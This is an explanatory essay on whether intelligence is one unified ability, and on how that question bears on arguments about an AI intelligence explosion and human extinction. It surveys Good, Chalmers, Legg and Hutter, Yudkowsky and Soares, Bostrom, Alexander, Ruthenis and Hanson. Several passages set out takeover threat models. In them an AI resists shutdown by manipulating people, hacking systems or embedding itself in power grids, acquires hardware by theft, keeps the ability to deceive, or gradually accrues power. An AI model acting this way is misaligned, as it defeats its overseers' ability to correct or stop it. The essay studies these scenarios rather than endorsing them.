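# Is intelligence one thing? A dividing question between those who fear catastrophe from AI and their skeptics

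## What it could mean for intelligence to be one thing

Part of the disagreement over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction is about what intelligence is. Those who expect catastrophe often reason as if intelligence were one general ability that engineers could raise far above the human level. Many of their critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, reply that "intelligence" is only a name for many separate skills and tools, so no single project could suddenly acquire them all.

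"Doomers" is an informal, sometimes hostile label for people who think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause human extinction or a lasting loss of control. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, record it as current usage, alongside "boomers" for the enthusiasts. This report uses it without judgement. A skeptic is someone who thinks that probability is small or the argument for it is unsound. Skeptics may still think AI is important. Hanson doubts that any AI will suddenly take over, but according to Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually.

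A crux is a belief such that changing your mind about it would change your conclusion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of Hanson's essays, identifies as a crux his doubt that a software system could rapidly leave human ability far behind. Some evidence suggests that the cruxes are beliefs of this kind. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that the opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and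 the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, a belief about whether intelligence is one thing is the sort of causal belief that could produce this pattern.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of mental tasks people can do, but definitions differ on how much of that range is required. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) describe one common version as AI that can do everything a human can do, and then ask whether humans are truly general themselves. Google DeepMind's definition, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, requires only that AI match humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Two people using different definitions could therefore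 agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly avoid the term for this reason. They write on the book's website, under *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, that the answer could be yes or no depending on what the questioner means. They prefer to talk about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Because this definition is based on performance, ten thousand unrelated programs behind one screen could meet it.

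The classic argument for expecting superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

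People who quote the passage often drop its ending, where Good added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was hardly a doomer, though, since his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

This argument depends heavily on its definition. Good stipulates a machine that is better at everything, so it is better at designing machines by definition. Engineers who approach that point one skill at a time have no such guarantee, because skill at design might come first or last. Good had earlier placed intelligence on a single scale in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one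 equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate that last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

Critics object to the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity, and they doubt that any non-arbitrary one exists. But in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows how the argument for an intelligence explosion can work without such a quantity.

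Chalmers first sets out the ordinary version of the argument, in which AI reaches the human level, then exceeds it, then far exceeds it. The last step rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, under which more intelligence brings proportionately more capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement never gets much past 21 percent.

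Chalmers then replaces "intelligence" with two capacities. The first is G, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that a system x can build into another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if G′(us) is greater than G(us) and G′ rises at least in proportion to G along the whole line of successors. Skill at programming AI might meet these conditions. The second capacity, H, is anything people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or to wage war. If a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H, an explosion in G also raises H. He summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that the systems use their powers to build successors and no disaster, ban or disinclination prevents it.

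So a question about correlation replaces the question of whether intelligence is one thing. Chalmers treats the answer as open. He also notes a possibility that should worry skeptics, which is that G could lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to build systems with H. For example, an AI that is superb at making AI but hopeless at diplomacy might still build another AI that is good at diplomacy.

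This leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one project or across the world economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) debates the first possibility, called *foom*, in which one project improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes the possibilities using k, which in nuclear engineering is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. For AI, the analogous number is how much further improvement each improvement in an AI's thinking makes possible. If k is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth across the whole world economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but concedes that Hanson had not confirmed it.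 If k is far above one, a single system rewrites its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and quickly overtakes the rest of the world.

### The g factor

Psychologists have their own sense in which intelligence is one thing. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who score high on one mental test usually score high on others, even tests as different as vocabulary and mathematics. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests in a battery the positive manifold. Spearman devised a statistical method, factor analysis, to extract what the scores have in common, and the resulting single factor is called the general factor, or g. In John Carroll's 1993 scheme, which Gottfredson (2011) describes in *Intelligence*, g sits above eight broad abilities, with dozens of narrow ones below those. Why the correlations exist is contested.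 Because g summarises differences among people, there would be no g factor to extract if everyone had the same scores, however clever everyone was.

### Four claims that debaters run together

The phrase "intelligence is one thing" can refer to at least four claims. The debate has no settled names for them, so the four names below were coined for this report.

*Unity of correlation* is the claim that those who are better at one mental task tend to be better at others. In people, this pattern is called the positive manifold. Abilities in the decathlon are correlated too. Across the population, good sprinters tend to be good long-jumpers, and are probably better than average with a javelin, even though no single organ produces athletic ability. Strong legs, good lungs and free time for training each help in several events, which is enough to make the results correlate.

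*Unity of mechanism* is the claim that one process or design inside the head or the machine produces competence across tasks. The reference entry *General intelligence* gives a typical statement of it. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver with an instinct for dams, while a human looks at both and imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. On this view, human brains have something that chimpanzee brains lack, and it amounts to a central capability for learning all sorts of things that evolution never installed as instincts. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call a similar view intelligence realism, and they think many AI researchers assume it without stating it. The decathlon shows that correlation can exist without a single mechanism, but a single mechanism can also exist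 without correlation. If one copy of a learning program is trained on chess and another on Portuguese, the same design yields two systems, neither better than the other all round.

*Unity of improvement* is the claim that improving one thing would raise ability at nearly everything. Computer hardware is an example, since a faster chip speeds up almost every program that runs on it. Having a single general mechanism does not guarantee unity of improvement, as an example from Chalmers shows. Suppose engineers copied a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron. The copy would have whatever general mechanism people have, but past a certain point, copying the brain more accurately would not make the copy cleverer. (Chalmers does think such copies would help researchers find a method that can be extended.) People are in much the same position. Their abilities correlate, but nobody has found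 a way to raise them all together. Gottfredson reports that training can raise narrow abilities but apparently cannot raise g.

I suspect this is where most of the confusion enters.

If intelligence were a single quantity, systems with more of it would be better at everything, so their abilities would be correlated. But correlated abilities don't by themselves show that such a quantity exists, because correlations can have other causes, as they do in athletics.

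*Unity of agency* is the claim that advanced abilities will sit in one integrated system pursuing one set of goals. Abilities can improve together without being unified in this way. Faster chips improved nearly all software without turning it into one agent, and the programs still serve millions of owners with conflicting goals. The engineer Eric Drexler bases his position on this distinction. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he argues that intelligence is a resource, not an entity, and that AI research is a set of tasks that AI systems increasingly perform. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he accepts that AI will speed up the improvement of AI, but says that what improves is a shared base of technology, not an agent trying to make itself smarter.

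The number of machines doesn't settle whether Drexler is right, because several machines can act as one. Good remarked in 1962 that it would be efficient for machines to communicate so closely that they acted as one, at which point whether they are "one machine or several" becomes a matter of definition. Yudkowsky likewise uses the word "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups. A single set of goals also doesn't require a single skill. A navy, for example, has one command and hundreds of trades.

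### Which step of the argument needs which claim

The standard argument for catastrophe has five steps: AI reaches the human level, it improves itself, it surpasses everyone, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody can stop it.

AI could reach human level even if all four claims were false. Engineers could get there skill by skill, and copying a brain would work even if nobody learned whether intelligence is one thing. Unity of mechanism matters for the timing, because if one design underlies most skills, one discovery could produce many of them together. There may be no definite date on which AI reaches human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of weighting tasks to get an overall score is arbitrary, so a system well above people at some tasks and below them at others has no clear place relative to "human level". This is a problem for anyone forecasting a date, but it does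 little to weaken the rest of the argument, which depends on particular abilities.

To improve itself, an AI has to be good at AI research in particular, so unity of correlation matters only when the gains have to spread to other abilities. The speed of the self-improvement loop, however, depends heavily on unity of improvement. If progress consists of finding better general learning methods, each discovery also makes the AI better at finding the next. But if it consists of building thousands of separate tools, most discoveries improve abilities unrelated to research, and k stays low. Even if intelligence were perfectly unified, diminishing returns could still stall the process.

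The step in which one project outruns everyone else assumes the most. It requires unity of improvement, and it requires the gains to stay inside the project that made them. If the mind is a large collection of modules that each do one kind of job, as Hanson thinks, a project that leads in a few would have to get the rest from others. But a skeptic can accept every kind of unity and still reject this step. In the chain of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted from his interview, LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, an argument that doesn't depend on modules.

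The step about goals requires something that has goals, and so at least a modest form of unity of agency. It does not depend on the other three claims. Consciousness is also irrelevant to it, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. Good made much the same point with homing missiles, which behave as if they were motivated. Whether the goals would conflict with ours depends on how people train and build these systems. If Drexler is right, the danger shifts to what people choose to do with AI, though a large number of separate systems, each with slightly wrong goals, would not obviously be safe.

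Another claim is that nobody could stop a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains why switching one off might fail: it could manipulate people, hack into systems, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. These are different skills, so anyone who expects all of them in a system that became powerful by being good at AI research must either assume unity of correlation or use Chalmers's loophole and let the system build what it lacks.

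Yudkowsky and Soares write that their argument requires only that AIs eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance. Under the heading *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* on their book's website, they grant that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious answer to which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they say, it starts to look silly to insist that the two are equally smart. Their argument therefore doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but the skills still have to belong to one AI or to several that cooperate.

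*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, also describes a slower route to catastrophe, in which superhuman AI systems gradually accrue power and resources because they can get them more easily than people can. This scenario doesn't require foom or a single project in the lead, so someone who agreed with Hanson about modules could still fear it.

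## Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Alexander: a general ability that can be raised as a whole

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to put every mind on one scale. They gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists, summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that as an equation. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter has worked there too.) They wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a program, whereas an IQ score only compares a person with other people.

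### Legg and Hutter's equation

The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. The formula multiplies each expected reward by 2 to the power of −K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

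A toy version with three environments shows how this works. The first two are Legg and Hutter's own examples. In one, the agent moves up or down, and on turn k it earns 2^(−k) if its move differs from the previous one. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The other is a playground slide. On turn k, resting at the bottom earns 2^(−k)/16, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down, which happens on the turn after a climb, earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns a total of 1/16, and one that climbs at every chance earns 1/3. The third environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning.

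Nobody can compute the true complexities, so suppose they are 5 bits for alternating, 8 for the slide and 20 for chess. (Twenty is far too low for chess, but it keeps the numbers readable.) The weights are then 1/32, 1/256 and about one in a million. A simple learner that masters the first two games and can't play chess scores 1/64 + 1/768, or about 0.017. Suppose also that a champion chess program presses the same button in every other environment, and that on the slide this button means "rest". It scores about 0.00025, roughly a seventieth as much, and resting at the bottom of the slide contributes 256 times as much to that score as winning at chess.

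Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a program that keeps a table of which action worked after each observation, because that program has some success in a great many environments. They are less sure that a person would score higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

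The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter's example is the IQ question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Someone who answers 10 prefers the simpler rule, and agents that do the same score higher under this weighting.

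This is sensible advice for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, but a stranger way to decide which abilities matter. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), yet the score depends almost completely on those at or below it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor altogether as a basis for the measure. Oldenburg and colleagues object to a more basic assumption behind the weights, that performance in different environments can be compared and added together. Someone who thinks intelligence is many things would deny this.

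The choice of reference machine matters too. Suppose the machine came with chess built in, so that chess took only 2 bits to describe while the two simple games took 10 and 13. The chess program would now score about 0.25 and the learner about 0.0005, which reverses the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could shift this way and hoped the effect would be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that intelligence measured this way is "entirely subjective".

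Even a perfect version of the score wouldn't show that intelligence is one thing in the sense that worries people. Economists add up steel, haircuts and opera into a single figure for national output, though no single thing produces all three. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't mind if a high-scoring agent were a huge table of answers prepared in advance. So their definition requires unity only in the modest sense that one agent collects one stream of reward. The agent's abilities needn't come from one mechanism or improve together.

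Their theory does give believers in unity further support by describing AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simple ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nothing in its rule is specific to chess or slides, but it learns to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent could. In theory, then, one procedure can produce competence at everything. But no computer could run AIXI, and Leike and Hutter found that a badly chosen reference machine makes it misbehave drastically. Real machines have limited computing power, so a shortcut that works for only one kind of problem can be very useful to them.

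### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's case starts from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in *General intelligence*, and doesn't depend on any equation. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains about three times as large, a small difference by biological standards. Yet people can learn physics, law and seamanship, none of which chimpanzees can learn.

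These abilities can't have evolved one at a time, because none of our ancestors needed them. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on their book's website, under *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but people have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal shells they designed.

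If one modest set of changes made people better at all these things at once, the things must have something in common. Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains and sees sword fighting and metalwork as unrelated trades. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement, might notice that both trades require correcting movements as they happen, so a better cerebellum would help with both. Yudkowsky calls the example hugely oversimplified, but he draws the general lesson that people probably underestimate how much mental work tasks share, because they can see how tasks differ but mostly can't see that work.

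He doesn't think the g factor is the right evidence for general intelligence, though he allows that it is some evidence, much weaker than the contrast with chimpanzees. He says someone trying to build the first airplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not look for a "Fly-Q" that explains why some pigeons turn more sharply than others.

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) starts from the same idea. It calls the rival view, that the mind is only a collection of modules, implausible given how readily people master new subjects. It attributes versions of that view to Hanson.

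One could object that the sample is biased. Astrophysics exists as a field because people turned out to be able to do it, and nobody has a list of the subjects that human brains can't grasp. But that doesn't explain why chimpanzees fail at all the subjects people have found. The comparison seems to me to be good evidence that many human skills share a foundation. (How much of the foundation is in the brain is harder to say, since people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities.)

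It is weaker evidence that the foundation is a single thing. In his summary, Yudkowsky lists new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and "other resources", and he says nobody knows how many items belong on the list. An engineer might find them all within a few years if there are three. If there are three hundred, human abilities still share a foundation, but building it looks much more like the slow accumulation of tools that Hanson expects.

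For safety, the most important question is how easily an AI can have one ability without another. Yudkowsky imagines someone proposing an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The proposal is silly because both take the same skill, and engineers would have to add something special to stop the AI from driving red cars. At the other extreme, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without being able to do anything else. Go also turned out not to require other abilities, which surprised some people. The serious disputes are about cases in between, such as whether an AI that is superhumanly good at engineering would be only a short step from being superhumanly good at manipulating people. The more strongly people believe in general intelligence, the shorter they think that step is.

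Yudkowsky's argument requires unity of mechanism, and a good deal of unity of correlation follows from that. It doesn't establish unity of improvement, and he says that belief in general intelligence can be separated from belief in rapid gains. An AI might overtake people by running faster, or because it could add new specialized skills more easily than a brain can. He finds that the two beliefs go together in practice, because work on the subproblems that many tasks share improves performance on all of those tasks. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about how large these gains might be.

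*The Problem*, another statement of the case for alarm, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably soon lead to AI that surpasses people "in all capacities". Its evidence includes board games and the prediction of protein structures, where programs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. These are good examples of AI passing the human level without stopping, but they are odd support for a claim about generality, since the systems were specialized.

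### Intelligence as prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcomes and away from others. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts company earnings and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, though neither works like a brain.

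The two best-known defenders of the idea that intelligence is real say that it has no particular inner workings. They explain under *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that they apply the word to capabilities, whatever produces them. They count charisma too. They say under *Isn’t intelligence overrated?* that they mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including the ability to move a crowd to tears.

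Prediction comes closer than steering to having an objective scale. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain. If its score is the probability it gave to whatever happened, reporting 80 percent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.8, so the rule rewards overstating confidence. If its score is the logarithm of that probability, it does best by reporting what it believes, and the total is the same whether rain and wind count as two questions or one. But a fair way to score each answer doesn't determine which questions to ask. Nobody can rank a weather forecaster against a bond trader without first deciding how much weather and bonds matter, which is Legg and Hutter's weighting problem again.

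Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, so two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why making AI more capable won't make it safe. As predictors improve, they converge on the same answers because there is only one world to predict, but no similar process leads a better steerer toward the goals people would choose for it.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting and so assumes the conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition. The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic.

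Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction itself requires steering. To predict something new about the physical world, a scientist may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course. This seems right for research, the ability an intelligence explosion depends on. But it doesn't show that a system would be an agent with lasting goals of its own, because the system could steer through an experiment and then stop. Their argument also depends on this unity of agency, which a definition can't establish.

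They also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess, but the methods behind AlphaGo, which DeepMind built for Go, later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. The resulting AI still couldn't fetch milk from the store. They admit they can't quantify any of this, because no mature formal theory of generality exists.

### Bostrom's scale

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sometimes treats intelligence as a quantity, though its definition of superintelligence doesn't require this. When Bostrom discusses how fast an AI might improve, he writes the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). The equation only makes sense if intelligence is a quantity. He also places the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a line,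 to suggest that an AI could pass through the whole human range quickly.

His list of routes to superintelligence rests on the same assumption. *SRG 4*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes the list, which includes improving biological brains, connecting brains to computers, and organizing people into better networks. These can all lead to superintelligence only if there is some common standard for comparing their results. *Superintelligence FAQ* states that standard explicitly, defining a superintelligence as a mind "much more intelligent than any human".

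Bostrom's argument about power is more careful. He breaks ability into six "superpowers", among them strategizing, social manipulation, hacking and technology research, and allows that a system might have some without the others. One of the six is the ability to improve its own intelligence, and he expects an AI with this ability to be able to acquire the rest. Chalmers noticed this loophole. The whole argument depends on one ability leading to the others, so it requires unity of improvement, but it doesn't require abilities to be correlated at the start.

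### Alexander's bundle of correlations

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion requires less than critics suppose. A post on Twitter had accused believers in such an explosion of Platonism, the view that abstract things such as Intelligence exist in their own right. Alexander replied in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that intelligence only has to exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that other concepts do.

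Alexander describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping things and so on. People say "stronger" because these claims are usually true or false together and listing them all would take too long. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. If arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength or winning fights, people would have good reason to stop using the word. Alexander says intelligence works the same way. Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he is smarter than Beethoven.

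Whether the word is useful then depends on how large the correlations are. Alexander gives 0.72 for the correlation between scores on the verbal and math sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and 0.76 for the correlation between grip strength in people's two hands. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 52 percent for the exam and 58 percent for the hands. Verbal and math scores go together almost as closely as the strength of a person's two hands, which is striking, but both sections of the SAT are timed written exams, and the same teenagers study for both.

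Alexander acknowledges that the abilities we group together as intelligence are only loosely related. Kasparov, one of the best chess players who ever lived, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is right to be amazed both that the score was so low and that someone known only for chess still scored in the top one percent.

He then extends the pattern beyond people. Humans do better than chimpanzees at both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when he wrote, did better at both than GPT-2. He attributes the difference among animals mainly to the number of neurons, and perhaps partly to a long childhood. He attributes the difference among AI models to much the same things, a larger network and more training data.

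Alexander draws on the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and keep losing to general methods that use more computing power. In Alexander's version, plans to program in "true understanding" always do worse than adding computing power and training data. He quotes a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander says sophisticated researchers spent years mocking the idea that a lump of "intelligence" could replace expert work on language or vision, but then OpenAI tried it and it worked.

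The bitter lesson is a better argument for the unity of intelligence than the SAT figures, which only describe how people differ. It concerns computing power, which engineers can add, and adding it has improved translation, programming and exam results together. Alexander's argument depends far more on this shared improvement than on g.

But it also creates a difficulty for the fastest versions of foom. If clever designs matter little and computing power matters a lot, an AI that is brilliant at designing AI gains less from that skill, because it still has to get chips. In Alexander's own scenario, an AI becomes better than people at designing chips, which makes larger AIs possible. Chip factories take time to build, and many companies can buy from them, so one project might find it hard to keep this kind of improvement to itself.

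Alexander's example of an explosion is deliberately dull. Someone puts steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone who opens it can take the steroids and become stronger still. He thinks people have already had intelligence explosions like this, first when they invented writing and later when they learned to prevent iodine deficiency, which raised the IQ of whole populations by a few points. In each example ability leads to more ability, but none shows that the process keeps going. In the steroid example, asking whether k is above one means asking whether there is another box behind the first, with a lid the person is now strong enough to open. Alexander leaves that open. He claims only to have shown that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and he refers readers elsewhere for reasons to expect one.

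### Whether a bundle is enough

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that g exists in people because people are built alike. Nearly everyone has working eyes, a long-term memory, language, and some ability to set and pursue goals, so people differ in how well the same parts work. AI systems don't share a design like this, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car. GPT-4 would have done very well on a written exam about football but couldn't have played in a match, while a trained monkey might be able to play but would fail the exam. The SAT can't reveal this sort of gap because both halves involve reading and writing.

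The objection does limit what human data can show about machines. But a defender of Alexander pointed out that it is less effective against the explosion argument itself, which is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities. The argument then requires that some ability in the bundle help in building better AI, and that the improved AI be better at other things as well. The defender also doubted that shared anatomy fully explains g, since g correlates even with reaction speed, which suggests that something about neurons in general contributes to it. For AI, the equivalent might be the amount of computation, or the efficiency of the software that nearly every laboratory uses.

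How much weaker "slightly" means depends on the second condition, that gains in AI research spread to the rest of the bundle. If they spread easily, a bundle behaves much like a single quantity, but if they don't, the result could be an extraordinary AI researcher that is mediocre at everything else. Factor analyses of AI models are relevant, but they measure how abilities vary across models, which isn't quite the same as how abilities change when someone improves a single model.

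### Pessimism from a yes

Alexander's argument relies on intelligence being unified as little as he can, while Thane Ruthenis relies on it as much as possible in his forum essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis says that his pessimism comes from this view, and he answers yes in a section headed "Is 'General Intelligence' a Thing?"

Ruthenis begins with the most pessimistic researchers, among whom he counts Yudkowsky and Soares, though he warns that they may not accept his account of their views. They think people will get only one chance to give a powerful AI the right goals, and that roughly right goals won't be enough. They also think nobody can remove an AI's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to do advanced engineering, and that weaker AIs won't be able to do the safety research for us. Ruthenis traces all of this to one belief, that general intelligence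 is binary. On this view, a system either has it or doesn't, and one that has it works differently inside and is far more capable than one that doesn't.

Ruthenis's main analogy is with Turing completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Extra speed can't make up for falling just short of this threshold. He thinks minds have a similar one. People can form a concept of anything with a mathematical structure, then treat that concept as a unit and reason about it, as when they think of a crowd of traders as a market. He argues that any agent in a world too large to fit inside its head would have to do the same, so there is probably only one way to be general.

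This view gives Ruthenis two reasons for pessimism. If deception and engineering both draw on the same core, nobody can remove one and keep the other. And if the core appears suddenly, what researchers learned from earlier systems was about a different kind of system. Ruthenis grants that a new core might start out weak, with little computing power and little influence on the rest of the system. But then safety methods could appear to work without addressing the core, and fail once it took over. He also includes goals in his definition, since every step of general reasoning has to be a step toward something. His position therefore requires the strictest form of unity of mechanism, as well as unity of agency, and he expects a jump rather than gradual improvement.

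In 2023 he doubted that language models had crossed the threshold. He thought they filled in ready-made templates from an enormous collection, which would explain how a model could solve 3 + vulpnftj after being told that vulpnftj equals −1. But he conceded that an outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish such a collection from a weak general intelligence, which is awkward for his theory because nearly everything in it depends on that difference.

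In the discussion under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, one reader traced the disagreement to Hanson's posts about foom and denied that any such threshold remains to be crossed. The reader used the computing analogy to support this denial, arguing that Turing completeness is an extremely low bar, which even a machine with a single instruction can meet, and that there is no further threshold above it. If minds are similar, we may have crossed the threshold long ago, and the remaining differences are in speed, memory and knowledge.

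People are a problem for the theory because they have the property but aren't superintelligent. One answer, in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, is that the general algorithm in a human mind runs on a limited brain and can't rewrite the instincts around it, and there is no reason an AI would stall at the same limits. That may be true, but it also means that having the property doesn't by itself make a system powerful, and that much depends on the resources around it.

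Someone can think of intelligence as one thing and still reject the threshold. *general intelligence is not that definite* calls the yes-or-no view confused and prefers to speak loosely of a scale of understanding and skill. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that generality comes in degrees. This matters for how pessimistic to be, because if generality arrives by degrees, engineers can practice on systems that have some of it. The claim that they will get only one chance would then need other support.

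## Robin Hanson: intelligence as a name for many good tools

Robin Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and was previously an AI researcher for nine years. He and Yudkowsky once shared a blog, and they have disagreed publicly about foom since 2008. Hanson doubts it largely because he thinks minds do well by containing many good tools.

Hanson expects machines to become very capable, and has always found it plausible that they will eventually beat people at nearly all mental tasks. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he thinks AI could cut that to a few months, extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth such as those from farming and industry. But he rejects the idea of a takeover that is both sudden and local, in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts out weaker than one person with ordinary tools and, within weeks, becomes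 stronger than everyone else put together.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, described in the first chapter of his book with Yudkowsky. Engineers often use one tool to improve another, and sometimes the help runs in a circle, with A helping them improve B, B helping with C, and C helping with A. When the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, all the tools can improve quickly. Most of these bursts of mutual improvement soon run out, and Hanson counts no more than three in human history that changed the growth rate of the world economy for long. UberTool plans to start one and keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

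UberTool's plan doesn't mention intelligence. Anyone who finds the plan absurd but thinks a self-improving AI could take over has to explain what makes the AI different.

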